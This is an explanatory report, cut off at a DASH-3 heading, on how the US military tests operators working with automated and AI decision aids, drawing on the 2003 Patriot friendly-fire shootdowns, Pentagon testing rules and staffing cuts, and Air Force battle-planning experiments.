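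On 2 April, two F/A-18s were flying back to their carrier past Karbala when a Patriot battery reported one of them as an Iraqi missile. The battalion command post also identified it as a missile, and seconds later a second battery did the same and judged itself to be the target. Each report made the others more convincing, according to the Central Command findings in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

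The reports were probably not independent. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference, and *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, explains that Patriot radars close together could create "ghost tracks" when they followed the same aircraft. Suppose each of two radars shows a false missile on 1% of occasions. Both will be wrong together once in 10,000 occasions if their errors are independent, but once in 100 if the same interference always affects both, in which case the second report adds no evidence.

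Accounts of the launch order differ. In Central Command's version, the command post ordered the launch of two missiles. In Hawley's version, the officer in charge there said "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. A launcher then fired by itself. The interceptor switched on its own seeker to search for the nonexistent missile and found the F/A-18 instead.

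*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) supports Hawley's version. Robert Riggs, a television reporter, was embedded with the battalion but left before the shootdown, and he relies on unnamed Army sources for that night. They told him that operators could have opened a tab showing whether the target was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone looked. The sequence is hard to establish because the battalion's data recorders were not working.

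Riggs also describes a near miss at another battery, about 100 miles to the south, where the symbol for the second F/A-18 changed to a missile. The officers there had more time, and they held their fire to examine the flight data despite orders to launch. The next day, the screens of the battery that had fired showed 15 missiles at once. Its officers no longer trusted the system and did not shoot. They were apparently right, but a crew that no longer believes any warning may also ignore a real one.

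### Findings from earlier tests

Patriot had fired on friendly aircraft in exercises long before 2003. UPI (2003) collected several examples soon after the shootdowns, and Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* adds one from 2000.

| When | Setting | Finding | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Exercise in which friendly fighters strayed into missile zones | Simulated shots at friendly aircraft 50% of the time with IFF and radio jammed, 6% with IFF restored | UPI |
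| 1993 | Joint test in airspace crowded with friendly aircraft and air defenses | "Unacceptably high levels" of simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft | UPI |
| 2000 | Joint field evaluation | Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice | Arms Control Association |
| Before 2003 | Series of operational tests | The automated engagement logic misclassified tracks | Hawley |
| Months before the invasion | Patriot battery stationed in Jordan | False missile tracks | Riggs |

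The operational tests are the most direct precedent because they concerned classification itself, whereas the 1988 and 1993 results had as much to do with jamming and airspace coordination. *Machine Failing* quotes the defense analyst Paul Scharre, who writes that testing had identified the specific risk of mistaking an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile. Patriot made this error with the Tornado. The false ballistic missiles were a newer problem. Soldiers told Riggs that they had never seen anything like them before Kuwait, and according to an internal Army report, nobody had passed on the experience of the battery in Jordan to units in Kuwait.

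The Army did not fully correct the misclassification in later software, and Hawley found that information about it never reached operator training or tactics. Instead, the Army assumed that operators would make up for the software's errors, and no test checked whether they could. In terms of the formula, testers knew that *a* was too low, but nobody had measured the *c* that the Army relied on. The Defense Science Board noted that IFF's encrypted mode had also performed poorly in many training exercises, and was "puzzled" that this had never led to a robust fix.

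In a 1992 paper, Hawley had warned about unquestioning use of automatic mode. Hawley has said that one of the Army's investigators told him after the war that the paper had predicted everything that happened.

### Authority to veto and ability to veto

US policy required "positive human control" of systems like Patriot. In Hawley's experience, developers and users considered this requirement met if there was "a warm body at the system's control station". The operators had the authority to refuse or abort a launch, but several things made that authority hard to use.

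Patriot crews had little practice with false alarms. After 1991 the Army cut training time and the experience of its crews, and it evaluated them on routine drills. The crew that shot down the Tornado was fully trained by the Army's standard, but the British inquiry found that this training had not focused on recognizing false alarms. In Kuwait the manufacturer's trainer could not reproduce the false tracks, so crews could not use it to practice holding their fire when one appeared.

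The crews also had to decide suddenly, after long stretches in which nothing happened. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's study, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". They had strong reasons to fire. Patriot's culture emphasized reacting quickly and trusting the system, and intelligence briefings had warned of chemical warheads around Karbala. If an operator doubted a correct warning, many soldiers could die.

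Hawley calls the result automation bias. The term fits the F/A-18 shootdown better than the Tornado one, because a speed reading that contradicted the label was apparently one tab away in the F/A-18 case, while the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had almost nothing within reach that contradicted the label. A test that counted both only as failures to override would miss this difference. For each seeded error, testers should record what contrary evidence was available and how many seconds it took to reach.

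An Army board later recommended a reprimand for the officer at the command post because he had not aborted the interceptors in flight. Hawley considered this hindsight. According to UPI, the pilot radioed that he had seen two missiles and died six seconds later, which suggests how little time there was. Central Command took no disciplinary action, although NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the command's investigation found violations of launch procedures.

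### Disagreement over the remedy

One way to prevent such shootdowns is to improve classification. The British inquiry wanted criteria that fitted the threat from Iraq. Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon operational testing, thought the radar was good enough to tell an aircraft from a missile and asked whether the software used its data properly. Testing the model alone can measure classification accuracy, but the test has to be very large. To show with 95% confidence that the software mistakes fewer than one friendly flight in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 friendly tracks without an error (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The test should include tracks that fail IFF and run several radars at once, since a single radar would not produce the interference suspected in the F/A-18 case. It also has to count real missiles that the narrower criteria miss.

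Hawley put more weight on the crews. He distinguishes expertise, the ability to think critically about an unfamiliar situation, from training in set routines. *Machine Failing* objects that even experienced operators could not have reduced the risk much, because they had so little time and information. The battery that held its fire on the second F/A-18 supports both views, because its officers knew what to check but also had longer to do it. A test could separate the effects of expertise and time by giving novice and expert crews the same seeded errors with 10, 30 or 60 seconds to respond. The test would have to report *s* as well as *c*, because otherwise crews that had merely learned to distrust everything would look like experts.

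The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control over each engagement. It accepted that heavy missile attacks call for a largely automatic system, and Hawley agrees that operators who must approve every shot could be overwhelmed. In a simulation presented in 1995, friendly aircraft strayed from their assigned paths for 30 to 79 seconds, and hostile aircraft for at least 90. UPI reports that waiting 60 seconds before firing would have cut friendly shootdowns by 86% without letting more hostile aircraft through. But against a ballistic missile, a minute's wait could be fatal. Testers would therefore need to compare the two modes in massed attacks as well as on single doubtful tracks, and count both the friendly aircraft shot down and the missiles that got through.

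*Machine Failing* traces the problem back to a development process that brought in operators only when the design was nearly finished. On this view, the team test has to start with prototypes, while developers can still change the design if the results are bad.

### What changed afterward

The Army added a control called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. Hawley describes it in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) as a step back from full automation. Training now includes incidents like those of 2003 and teaches operators to question the system's classifications, but as of 2017 the courses were not much longer than before.

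In 2006 the Army tested new Patriot software, together with a new battalion-level center meant to improve officers' picture of the airspace. Crews still shot down friendly aircraft too often in the test, for reasons similar to those in Iraq. But Hawley's team had already seen that the test unit was not meeting its training objectives, so no one could tell from the result how much of the failure was due to the software rather than the crews. Testers also rescripted events to work around the crews' weaknesses, which made the test easier in the respect that mattered. The request to release the software largely ignored the human-performance problems.

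After a later test, the Pentagon's director of operational testing concluded that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. Hawley's team demonstrated a more demanding form of training with an operational unit and got good results. Units could then buy the extra equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered more important. In 2017 Hawley wrote that incidents like those in Iraq still occurred in tests of Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script.

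Army procedure helps explain why these findings had so little effect. When a test reveals a fault in equipment, the program manager must submit a plan to correct it, and the Army's independent evaluator monitors progress. After the 2006 test, the evaluator concluded that it had no authority to demand such a plan from the commands responsible for training. It could tell them about the problem, but they did not have to reply.

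## The Pentagon's rules and guidance for testing operators with AI

Since the 2006 Patriot test, Pentagon guidance has moved toward testing equipment and crews together. In April 2024, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) issued a voluntary framework for HSI testing of AI-enabled systems. In December 2024, the Pentagon's operational test office issued a manual that programs must follow, but it doesn't cover generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and many AI agents.

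### Where HSI testing fits

The CDAO's guidance describes HSI testing alongside three other kinds of testing. Model testing evaluates the model alone. Systems-integration testing checks whether the model still works once engineers connect it to sensors, networks and displays. HSI testing examines whether operators can understand the system and do their job well with it. Operational testing checks whether the whole system works when representative users carry out realistic missions with it.

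The 2003 loss of the Tornado involved three problems that call for different tests. The software's misclassification of the aircraft was a model error, the query codes that the battery had not loaded were an integration problem, and the crew's lack of practice with false alarms was an issue for HSI testing. An operational test with broken transponders and poor communications might have exposed all three problems at once, but it would have been a slow and expensive way to find any single cause.

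HSI and operational testing overlap because both need people to operate the system. They differ mainly in timing and purpose. Testers can run an HSI test on a prototype, or on a mock-up that replays recorded outputs, and they can pause it to ask an operator what she was thinking. An operational test usually comes when the design is nearly finished, and pausing it would make it less realistic.

### Thirteen concepts along the OODA loop

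The framework arranges 13 concepts along the OODA loop, with seven under observe and orient, three under decide and three under act. More than half thus concern what operators perceive and understand before they decide. The designers of the Navy's TADMUS displays also emphasized this stage, because most of the decisions they counted in Aegis combat centers were about what was happening. Several of the framework's concepts apply directly to the failures aboard the Vincennes and in the Patriot batteries.

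A mental model is the operator's working idea of how the aid behaves and why. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would have needed to know that the computer was matching flight paths against missiles from around the world, not just Iraqi ones. Testers can measure a mental model by showing an officer a new contact and asking how the aid will label it. An officer who predicts 18 out of 20 labels correctly understands the aid better than one who predicts 11, even if both say it is easy to use.

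Boundary awareness is knowing where the aid stops being reliable. An officer may predict the aid's labels well over open sea but not know that it does worse near a civilian air route. To test for this awareness, testers must include conditions where the aid often fails. If officers check its labels as rarely there as they do where it is reliable, they have not noticed the boundary or do not know what to do about it.

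Situational awareness concerns the world outside the aid. The Vincennes crew's consoles showed correct altitudes, but some of the crew believed the airliner was descending. To test awareness, evaluators would ask operators whether the contact was climbing and where it would be in a minute. An operator can have good awareness of the aid and poor awareness of the airspace, or the reverse, so a score for one does not measure the other.

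Trust is an attitude and reliance is behavior, so an officer may distrust an aid and still follow it because there is no time for anything else. Another may trust it and still call every aircraft on the radio because the rules require it. A test mainly needs to establish whether trust and reliance both vary with the aid's actual performance. A program that only tries to raise trust could make its operators worse at catching errors.

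Workload matters partly because checking the aid's output takes time. If an aid saves an officer 20 seconds per contact and the commander responds by giving her twice as many contacts, she may have no more time to check than before. Testers therefore need to test with as many contacts as the unit expects in service, and then with more.

Function allocation is the division of tasks between the person and the software. Patriot's semi-automatic and automatic modes are two such allocations. A test can compare allocations by having the same crews work under each. For example, the aid might label every contact in one run and flag only the doubtful ones in another.

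The loop is a convenient way to organize these concepts, but they can affect more than one stage. Trust affects whether an officer looks at the raw data as well as whether he follows the advice, and workload affects every stage. A tester who assigns one measure to each stage could miss that a display speeds up the decision by discouraging observation.

### How the main instruments work and fail

The best-known measure of situational awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which the engineer Mica Endsley developed in the 1980s. Testers freeze a simulation at moments the operator cannot predict, blank the screens and ask questions. They might ask the watch officer how high a contact is flying, whether it poses a threat, and whether it will come within missile range in the next two minutes. They then compare the answers with the simulator's record. The TADMUS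 researchers used a version of this method.

The answers need careful scoring because some will be right by chance. If half of all contacts are climbing and half are descending, an officer who knows nothing will get the direction right half the time. A crew that scores 70% may know the answer for only 40% of contacts and be guessing on the rest (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.70). SAGAT also relies on memory. An officer who has forgotten an altitude but could find it in half a second will look unaware, although looking it up may be a good way to work. The questions can also teach people what to watch for, so awareness may improve during the test for reasons unrelated to the aid. Finally, SAGAT requires freezing the exercise, which is impossible in a live exercise with aircraft in the air.

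The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) avoids the freeze. The operator keeps working with the screens on, and a signal shows that a question is waiting. When the operator accepts it, the tester asks the question and times the answer. The delay before accepting roughly indicates workload. The time taken to answer roughly indicates awareness, because a person who understands the situation already knows the answer or where to find it. But the question is an extra task, and a very busy operator may ignore it until the difficult part is over, so the test will lack measurements from the difficult moments, which matter most. Answering also makes the operator look at something they might otherwise have overlooked.

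Self-ratings of awareness are much easier to collect. One common questionnaire, the Situational Awareness Rating Technique (SART), asks operators to rate the demands on their attention, the attention they had available and how well they understood the situation. The score is understanding minus the difference between demand and supply, so it can fall when the situation gets busier, even if the operator fully understood it. A bigger problem is that people cannot report what they failed to notice. An operator who mistakes an airliner for a diving fighter may sincerely rate his own awareness as high.

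The standard questionnaire for workload is the NASA Task Load Index. Operators rate six items from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance (with 0 for good and 100 for poor), effort and frustration. In the original version, they also choose which item in each of the 15 possible pairs contributed more to their workload. The number of times they choose an item becomes its weight. Many testers skip this step and take a simple average of the ratings.

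| Item | Rating | Times chosen | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 4 | 320 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 85 | 5 | 425 |
| Performance | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | 70 | 3 | 210 |
| Frustration | 45 | 1 | 45 |
| **Score** | **55 (simple average)** | **15** | **72 (1,080 ÷ 15)** |

The officer in this invented example has a workload of 55 by one method and 72 by the other, so testers should choose the method before they see the results. Neither score shows when the load occurred. If 24 minutes of a scenario are quiet and one is frantic, a rating at the end blends them, and the Patriot crews' problem arose in a minute like the frantic one. A lower score can also mean that the officer has stopped checking the aid's labels, which makes the job easier.

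Trust questionnaires have a similar weakness. A widely used one, by Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury, asks people how far they agree with 12 statements about a system, some about suspicion and some about confidence. A tester cannot tell whether a trust score of 5 out of 7 is too high without knowing how good the aid is. It is more useful to ask people how often they expect the aid to be right. Suppose officers expect it to get nine contacts in ten right both over open sea and near the air route. In the earlier example, its true accuracy was 97% over open sea, where the officers are 7 points too pessimistic, and 70% near the route, where they are 20 points too optimistic. A single rating of overall trust would hide both errors.

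Testers can also measure reliance from the computer's log, which shows the labels the officer followed, those he overrode, and what he opened before deciding. This is the closest of these measures to the outcome that matters. But the log cannot show why an officer agreed with a label, or whether he read the evidence after opening it. It also leaves out any checks he made outside the software, such as looking at another screen or asking a colleague.

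### Three kinds of evidence, ordinary crews and voluntary use

The framework recommends combining behavioral data, surveys and interviews because each has weaknesses on its own. Suppose the log shows an officer overriding six correct labels in a row, and his questionnaire shows low trust. An interview might reveal that he had distrusted the aid since it mislabeled an airliner during practice, or that the label appeared several seconds after he had made up his mind. Training would address the first problem, and faster software would address the second. But people forget, make their reasoning sound neater than it was and sometimes give the answer they think the tester wants, so an explanation from an interview is best checked against the log or in another run.

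The framework also warns against "golden crews", meaning hand-picked operators who are much better than the people who will use the system in service. The distortion they cause can be hard to see in average accuracy. In the worked example, ordinary officers catch 30% of the aid's errors and team accuracy is 85.8%. If a golden crew catches 60%, team accuracy rises only three points, to 88.8%. But the golden crew lets through 40 wrong labels per 1,000 contacts, compared with 70 for the ordinary crew.

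Experts are still useful early on, because they can often explain what is wrong with a design. An unusually weak crew also causes trouble, as in the 2006 Patriot test. Testers should record each operator's experience and training, and recruit a range like that in the units that will receive the aid.

Requiring operators to use the system during a test may also distort the results. If everyone is ordered to use an aid, a usage rate of 100% does not show whether they find it helpful. Operators who would normally go back to the radar picture may keep struggling with the software, which makes it look worse than it would be in practice, or they may follow it because they think the test is about following it.

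Letting officers choose whether to use an aid creates a different problem, because those who choose it may be the most skilled or the most overloaded. Testers can borrow a solution from medical trials by assigning access at random, leaving use voluntary, and comparing everyone who had access with everyone who did not. If access raises accuracy by three points and 60% of officers with access use the aid, the gain among those users is about five points (3 ÷ 0.6), provided that access makes no difference to the others. A commander should expect the three-point gain from issuing the aid, while the five-point figure is more useful to its designers.

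### What the binding manual requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024, governs operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Live-fire testing examines how well weapons destroy targets and survive attack. Operational testers "may" test the AI model by itself, but this is not enough under the manual, because their testing of the integrated system "must" include the human-machine team. Every program's test strategy must also include a plan for evaluating human-machine teaming.

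The manual has a list of things to evaluate under "human-machine integration". Much of it corresponds to the framework's concepts, with some gaps:

| Concept in the framework | Nearest requirement in the manual | What the requirement leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mental models | Whether users can predict and interpret the system's actions | How to measure it |
| Boundary awareness | The same ability when the system leaves its expected performance range | How far outside the range to test |
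| Situational awareness | No separate item | Whether users understand the outside situation |
| Trust and reliance | The "existence of confidence" between user and system | Whether the confidence is deserved |
| Workload | How much work the system can handle | How much work the operator can handle |
| Function allocation | The tasks of the whole system, including the human | Whether another division would work better |

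The workload entry is easy to misread as referring to the software's workload, so a program could satisfy it by showing that the software processes 500 tracks at once, regardless of the effect on the officer viewing them. Elsewhere, the manual calls for "cognitive and physiological assessments" of operators, which gives testers grounds to measure the officer's workload. The wording on confidence sets a weaker standard than calibrated trust, because operators can be very confident in a bad aid.

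Testers have to evaluate the user's ability to recognize and react to unexpected system behavior. This comes very close to measuring *c*, the share of cases that operators get right when the aid is wrong. For a decision aid, seeded errors would be the obvious way to do this, but the manual does not prescribe them. It also does not set a number of operators or call for a comparison with people working unaided. Two programs could therefore comply and produce evidence of very different quality.

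The requirements for data are stricter. Testers must have an independent set of cases that the developers have never seen, including some unlike the training data and some with faulty inputs. Testing must keep pace with changes to the model and continue after the system enters service.

The manual's biggest gap is that it excludes generative AI, reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards) and other advanced types until test procedures for them mature. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labeled examples, as an aircraft classifier might. Its instructions to testers still include planning for "hallucinations", which its glossary defines as a fault of generated content.

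One technical reason for caution is that testers can mark an aircraft label right or wrong, but a generated battle plan may be sound in most respects and disastrous in one. Another is that operators can question a generative aid and get a new answer, so two officers working on the same case may see different advice. These differences make it difficult to calculate *s* and *c* in the usual way. Testers can partly solve this by showing every operator the same recorded outputs, but then operators can't question the aid, which may be how they would discover a mistake.

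The exclusion does not exempt generative aids from all testing, because the Pentagon's general instruction on operational testing remains in place. But they miss the specific requirements on human-machine integration. There is no sign yet of a revision. The Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the official list, includes changes to other manuals as late as 10 July 2026 and shows none to this one. (The Trump administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War, although only Congress can change its legal name.)

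### What the guidebooks add

According to CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information center, manuals set out what testers must do, and guidebooks give practitioners detailed advice on how to do it. Two guidebooks from 2025 cover developmental testing, which happens while engineers are still building the system. The National Academies say developmental testing differs from operational testing in its purpose, which is to help with engineering design and verify that a product meets its technical specifications.

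The Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (February 2025) brings operators into this earlier stage, developmental testing. Its foreword lists HSI, calibrated trust and human-machine teaming among the areas to test to avoid costly rework later. It also calls for sharing the results with the people planning how a unit will use the system, since they develop that plan alongside the software. A companion, the *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025), covers systems that act on their own and includes the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons.

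The reference to calibrated trust improves on the manual's "confidence", and early testing addresses the complaint in *Machine Failing* that Patriot's developers brought in operators too late. But this is still guidance, and in December 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended that the Pentagon write similar practices into its policies: early involvement of testers, repeated rounds of testing and continuing input from users. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the report's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

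### Fewer people to check the tests

The armed services run most operational tests, and the Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees them. Congress created the office in 1983 to get an independent view of major weapons. For programs on its oversight list, DOT&E also decides whether to allow exceptions to the AI manual. The office therefore has considerable influence over whether programs test operators properly.

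In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to shrink. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) quotes his reason, that the office performed "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions". Published staff counts differ, but according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), authorized civilian positions fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. The land warfare group fell from 19 positions to four, then rose to five, while the cyber group fell from ten to five, then rose to nine.

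The oversight list also shrank, from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after several years between 237 and 266. Some of the removals were routine. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) attributes the removals to completed testing, cancellations, mergers and decisions by DOT&E that a program no longer needed oversight. There were about three programs per authorized civilian position before the cuts and just under four in January 2026. This ratio is crude because it counts office staff and leaves out military personnel, and it would be considerably higher if the list had not shrunk.

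The remaining DOT&E staff told GAO that they had taken on more programs, some in fields they did not know, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. A stopped support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. The staff were judging cuts to their own office, which had just lost most of its civilian posts, and GAO does not identify a defective weapon that reached troops as a result. Still, a reviewer needs expertise to notice that a test used a golden crew or measured the software's workload instead of the officer's. DOT&E lists AI among the fields in which the Pentagon must recruit and train testers.

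The CDAO, the office behind the HSI framework, reported to the deputy secretary of defense until August 2025, when the Pentagon placed it under the research and engineering chief, according to GAO's October 2026 report *Artificial Intelligence*. One CDAO division had been responsible for both building trust in AI through rigorous testing and removing policy barriers to its use. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten positions by February 2026.

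The CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026 (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). The new name follows a presidential order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage and does not refer to a new technology. The office's existing programs were to continue. But Vincent (*Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, 2026) found that its redesigned website named only the two most senior officials, so outsiders can no longer look up who is responsible for what.

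### Faster fielding or independent tests

The Department of War (2026) set out its new AI policy in a memorandum that Hegseth issued on 9 January. The memorandum describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to remove. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements that do not come from statute. The board cannot abolish the operational tests that Congress requires, but it appears able to waive much of the detail in the AI manual, including its list on human-machine integration. The memorandum also calls for the newest commercial models to be in use within 30 days of their public release.

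Supporters of this policy have a serious argument, because a year-long test of a model that its developer replaces every few months produces a report on software nobody uses any more. Delay also leaves operators with a worse aid. In the worked example, raising the aid's accuracy from 90% to 95% would raise officers' accuracy from 85.8% to 87.4% (0.95 × 0.92), even if they became complacent and stopped catching its errors. The number of wrong labels that get through would fall from 70 to 50 per 1,000 contacts.

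Field use can also reveal problems that a scripted test misses. The memorandum calls for continuous experiments in which operators try new tools and developers respond within days. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress in May that combat operations had already shown that AI-enabled warfare works and that the remaining question was how to scale it. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, argues that some test safety rules suit crewed aircraft better than uncrewed systems and slow testing unnecessarily. It also accepts that a model's technical scores may not predict how it performs in operations.

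That last point is the weakness in the argument for speed, because the gain in the example depends on the new model being right 95% of the time on the contacts the ship will meet. A public release shows how a model does on its developer's benchmarks, which probably include few examples of Iranian airliners. If accuracy drops to 60% near an air route and officers have learned to stop checking, the new version could be much more dangerous there and still look better on average.

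Feedback from users won't reliably catch this, because automation bias produces errors that operators don't notice and so can't report. Most of a wartime unit's decisions also have no known right answer to check against, and the truth about a target may emerge months later or never. Rapid field trials are a good way to find a confusing menu or a slow display, but to measure *c*, testers have to know the right answers in advance and include cases where the aid is wrong.

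The memorandum also makes usage harder to interpret. It requires the CDAO to track how much people use each AI system and how it affects missions, and to base future funding mainly on those measures. Exercises without meaningful use of AI face a review of their resources. Commanders will therefore have a budgetary reason to encourage use, so high usage will be poor evidence that operators find a system worth using. The framework's objection to compulsory use applies here too, on a much larger scale.

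Independence matters because a program office that has promised a system by a certain date has reasons to interpret a doubtful result favorably. Former officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* thought the cuts could speed up fielding but would weaken this outside check. Other former officials, in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025), expected second opinions to get worse but did not think systems would necessarily be less safe, since the services would continue to test them.

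Both groups can cite Patriot's history. The Army discovered the misclassification before 2003 without an outside office, but an outside office, DOT&E, later faulted the Army's training standard, and even then the Army changed little. An independent tester can stop a program from leaving a problem out of its reports, but fixing the problem also takes authority over training and fielding.

Testers could reduce the conflict between speed and independence by keeping a permanent test ready. Suppose an independent team maintains a simulator, a secret bank of cases and a list of available officers from ordinary units. When a new model arrives, 20 officers each work through a set of contacts that includes ten seeded errors. With four workstations and one officer a day at each, the runs take five working days. If all 200 responses to errors were independent, they would give an estimate of *c* accurate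 to within about seven percentage points. The true margin would be wider because responses from the same officer tend to be alike, but the test would still detect a large drop in checking and fit within the 30-day limit. The team would need permanent staff and would have to replace the cases regularly so that neither officers nor developers could learn them.

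## The Air Force's battle-planning experiments of 2025 and 2026

The US Air Force already has much of what it would need to test operators quickly. One of its squadrons runs an unclassified office in downtown Las Vegas, with a simulator, veteran scenario writers and a regular supply of officers. Since April 2025 it has hosted a series of two-week events called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Companies write planning software during each event, and military crews try it in simulated battles.

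The operators are air battle managers, who follow a fight on screens and direct aircraft toward targets, tankers or safety. The Air Force has broken command and control down into 52 decisions, 13 of which belong to battle management, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*. The three events of 2025 each covered one of these 13 decisions, in the order a crew would face them. MASH, the "Multi" version of May 2026, combined those three decisions.

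| Event | Task for the software | Operators | What the published results compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1, April 2025 | List possible actions against an object | US and Canadian | People alone with people using tools, and with tools alone |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | Choose weapons for a known target | US | People alone with tools alone |
| DASH-3, September 2025 | Build complete courses of action | US, Canadian and British | People alone with tools alone |
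| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | US Air Force and Space Force | One captain's estimate, with and without a tool |
| DASH, July 2026 | Recommend actions and build courses of action | US Air Force and Space Force | No figures |

A course of action is a proposed plan for achieving a military objective with given forces. The Air Force has not published a full set of accuracy figures (for people alone, the tool alone, and people with the tool) from any of these experiments.

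### DASH-1: seven times faster

In DASH-1, the software had to list what a crew could do about something on the battlefield, such as attack, rescue or resupply it, within the rules of engagement. Four companies and a team of military coders built tools. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes a comparison in which crews first worked through a scenario with their usual equipment, then faced similar scenarios with the new tools. Deb Henley works in Air Force public affairs, and many of the official figures come from her releases.

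Crews using the tools made decisions seven times faster on average. This is the only measured gain in the series that the Air Force attributes to people working with the software. The other DASH-1 results describe the software's own output. The software responded to more than twice as many "dilemmas" as the crews did alone, produced three times as many valid solutions, and made errors at about the human rate.

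The speed figure measures crews working with the tools, while the error figure measures the tools alone. A crew that accepted every recommendation unread could therefore have decided much faster while making errors at the same rate as crews without the tools. To rule this out, the Air Force would need to publish how often crews using the tools were right, both when the tool was right and when it was wrong.

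### DASH-2: ten plans in eight seconds

DASH-2 moved on to testing tools that help choose weapons. The choice is slow because one target may need a bomb on one aircraft, another weapon on a second, a supporting intelligence aircraft and a data link between them. The tools read each tasking order and gave the battle manager a ranked list of options, often with reasons.

Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the project, said that staff took about 16 minutes to produce three courses of action, while the software took about eight seconds to produce ten. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) converted these figures into a speed per plan. Staff took about 320 seconds per plan and the software about 0.8 seconds, which makes the software about 400 times as fast.

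The division is correct, but a commander carries out only one plan, and someone has to read it first. Here is the same comparison with an invented checking time of one minute per machine plan, assuming that staff need no extra time to check their own plans.

| What the clock covers | Staff | With the tool | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating one plan, on average | 320 s | 0.8 s | 400 |
| Generating the whole set | 960 s | 8 s | 120 |
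| Generating the set and checking the top plan | 960 s | 68 s | 14 |
| Generating the set and checking all ten | 960 s | 608 s | 1.6 |

If the crew took two minutes to check each plan, checking all ten would make it slower than it was without the tool. Extra plans raise the "400 times" figure even though they give the crew more to read.

Other published figures from DASH-2 are hard to reconcile. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the project, said in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* that the machines made recommendations 16 times faster and produced 30 times as many solutions. Sixteen times faster than 16 minutes is one minute, not eight seconds. Ohlund also said that two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour. Staff who make three plans in 16 minutes would make about 11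 in an hour, so 6,000 is more than 500 times as many. One battle manager estimated that the unaided process took about 10 minutes. Some of these figures may be averages over seven tools of very different quality, and the officials may have counted "solutions" differently.

All of these multipliers compare the tool alone with people alone. The final demonstrations also compared unaided crews with crews using the tools, measuring speed, quantity and quality, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. The results of that comparison would be more useful than the count of 6,000, because no crew can read 300 options per problem. In practice, a crew would choose from the ones the software ranked near the top.

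### Equal error rates and unviable plans

The official account of DASH-2 described the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". Claude told reporters in September 2025 that the machine plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* noted the difference in tone between his remarks and the official account.

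Both statements can be true if the crews' own plans often failed too. Ohlund said that one company's recommendations were valid about 70% of the time and that a single fix would have raised this above 90%. Suppose the crews also got 70% right. Then about one of their three plans would be bad, as would three of the software's ten and 1,800 of its 6,000. The error rate is the same, but the person checking the software's output has many more bad plans to find.

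The mistakes also differ in kind. Claude gave the example of a tool that proposed an infrared-guided weapon when the sky was cloudy. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the squadron, said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* that some tools made errors because the Air Force had not given them any weather variables. A person would have considered the weather without being told. Breaking Defense noted that such subtle errors take more expertise to catch than absurd ones.

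A missing variable also tends to spoil many plans at once. If each of ten plans had an independent 30% chance of failing, the chance that all ten failed would be about six in a million (0.3¹⁰). If one oversight instead ruined all ten plans on 30% of problems, the crew would have nothing usable on those problems, even though average validity is 70% in both cases. A test should therefore report how often the list contains at least one good plan, and how often the crew picks a good one.

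### DASH-3: 97% against 48%

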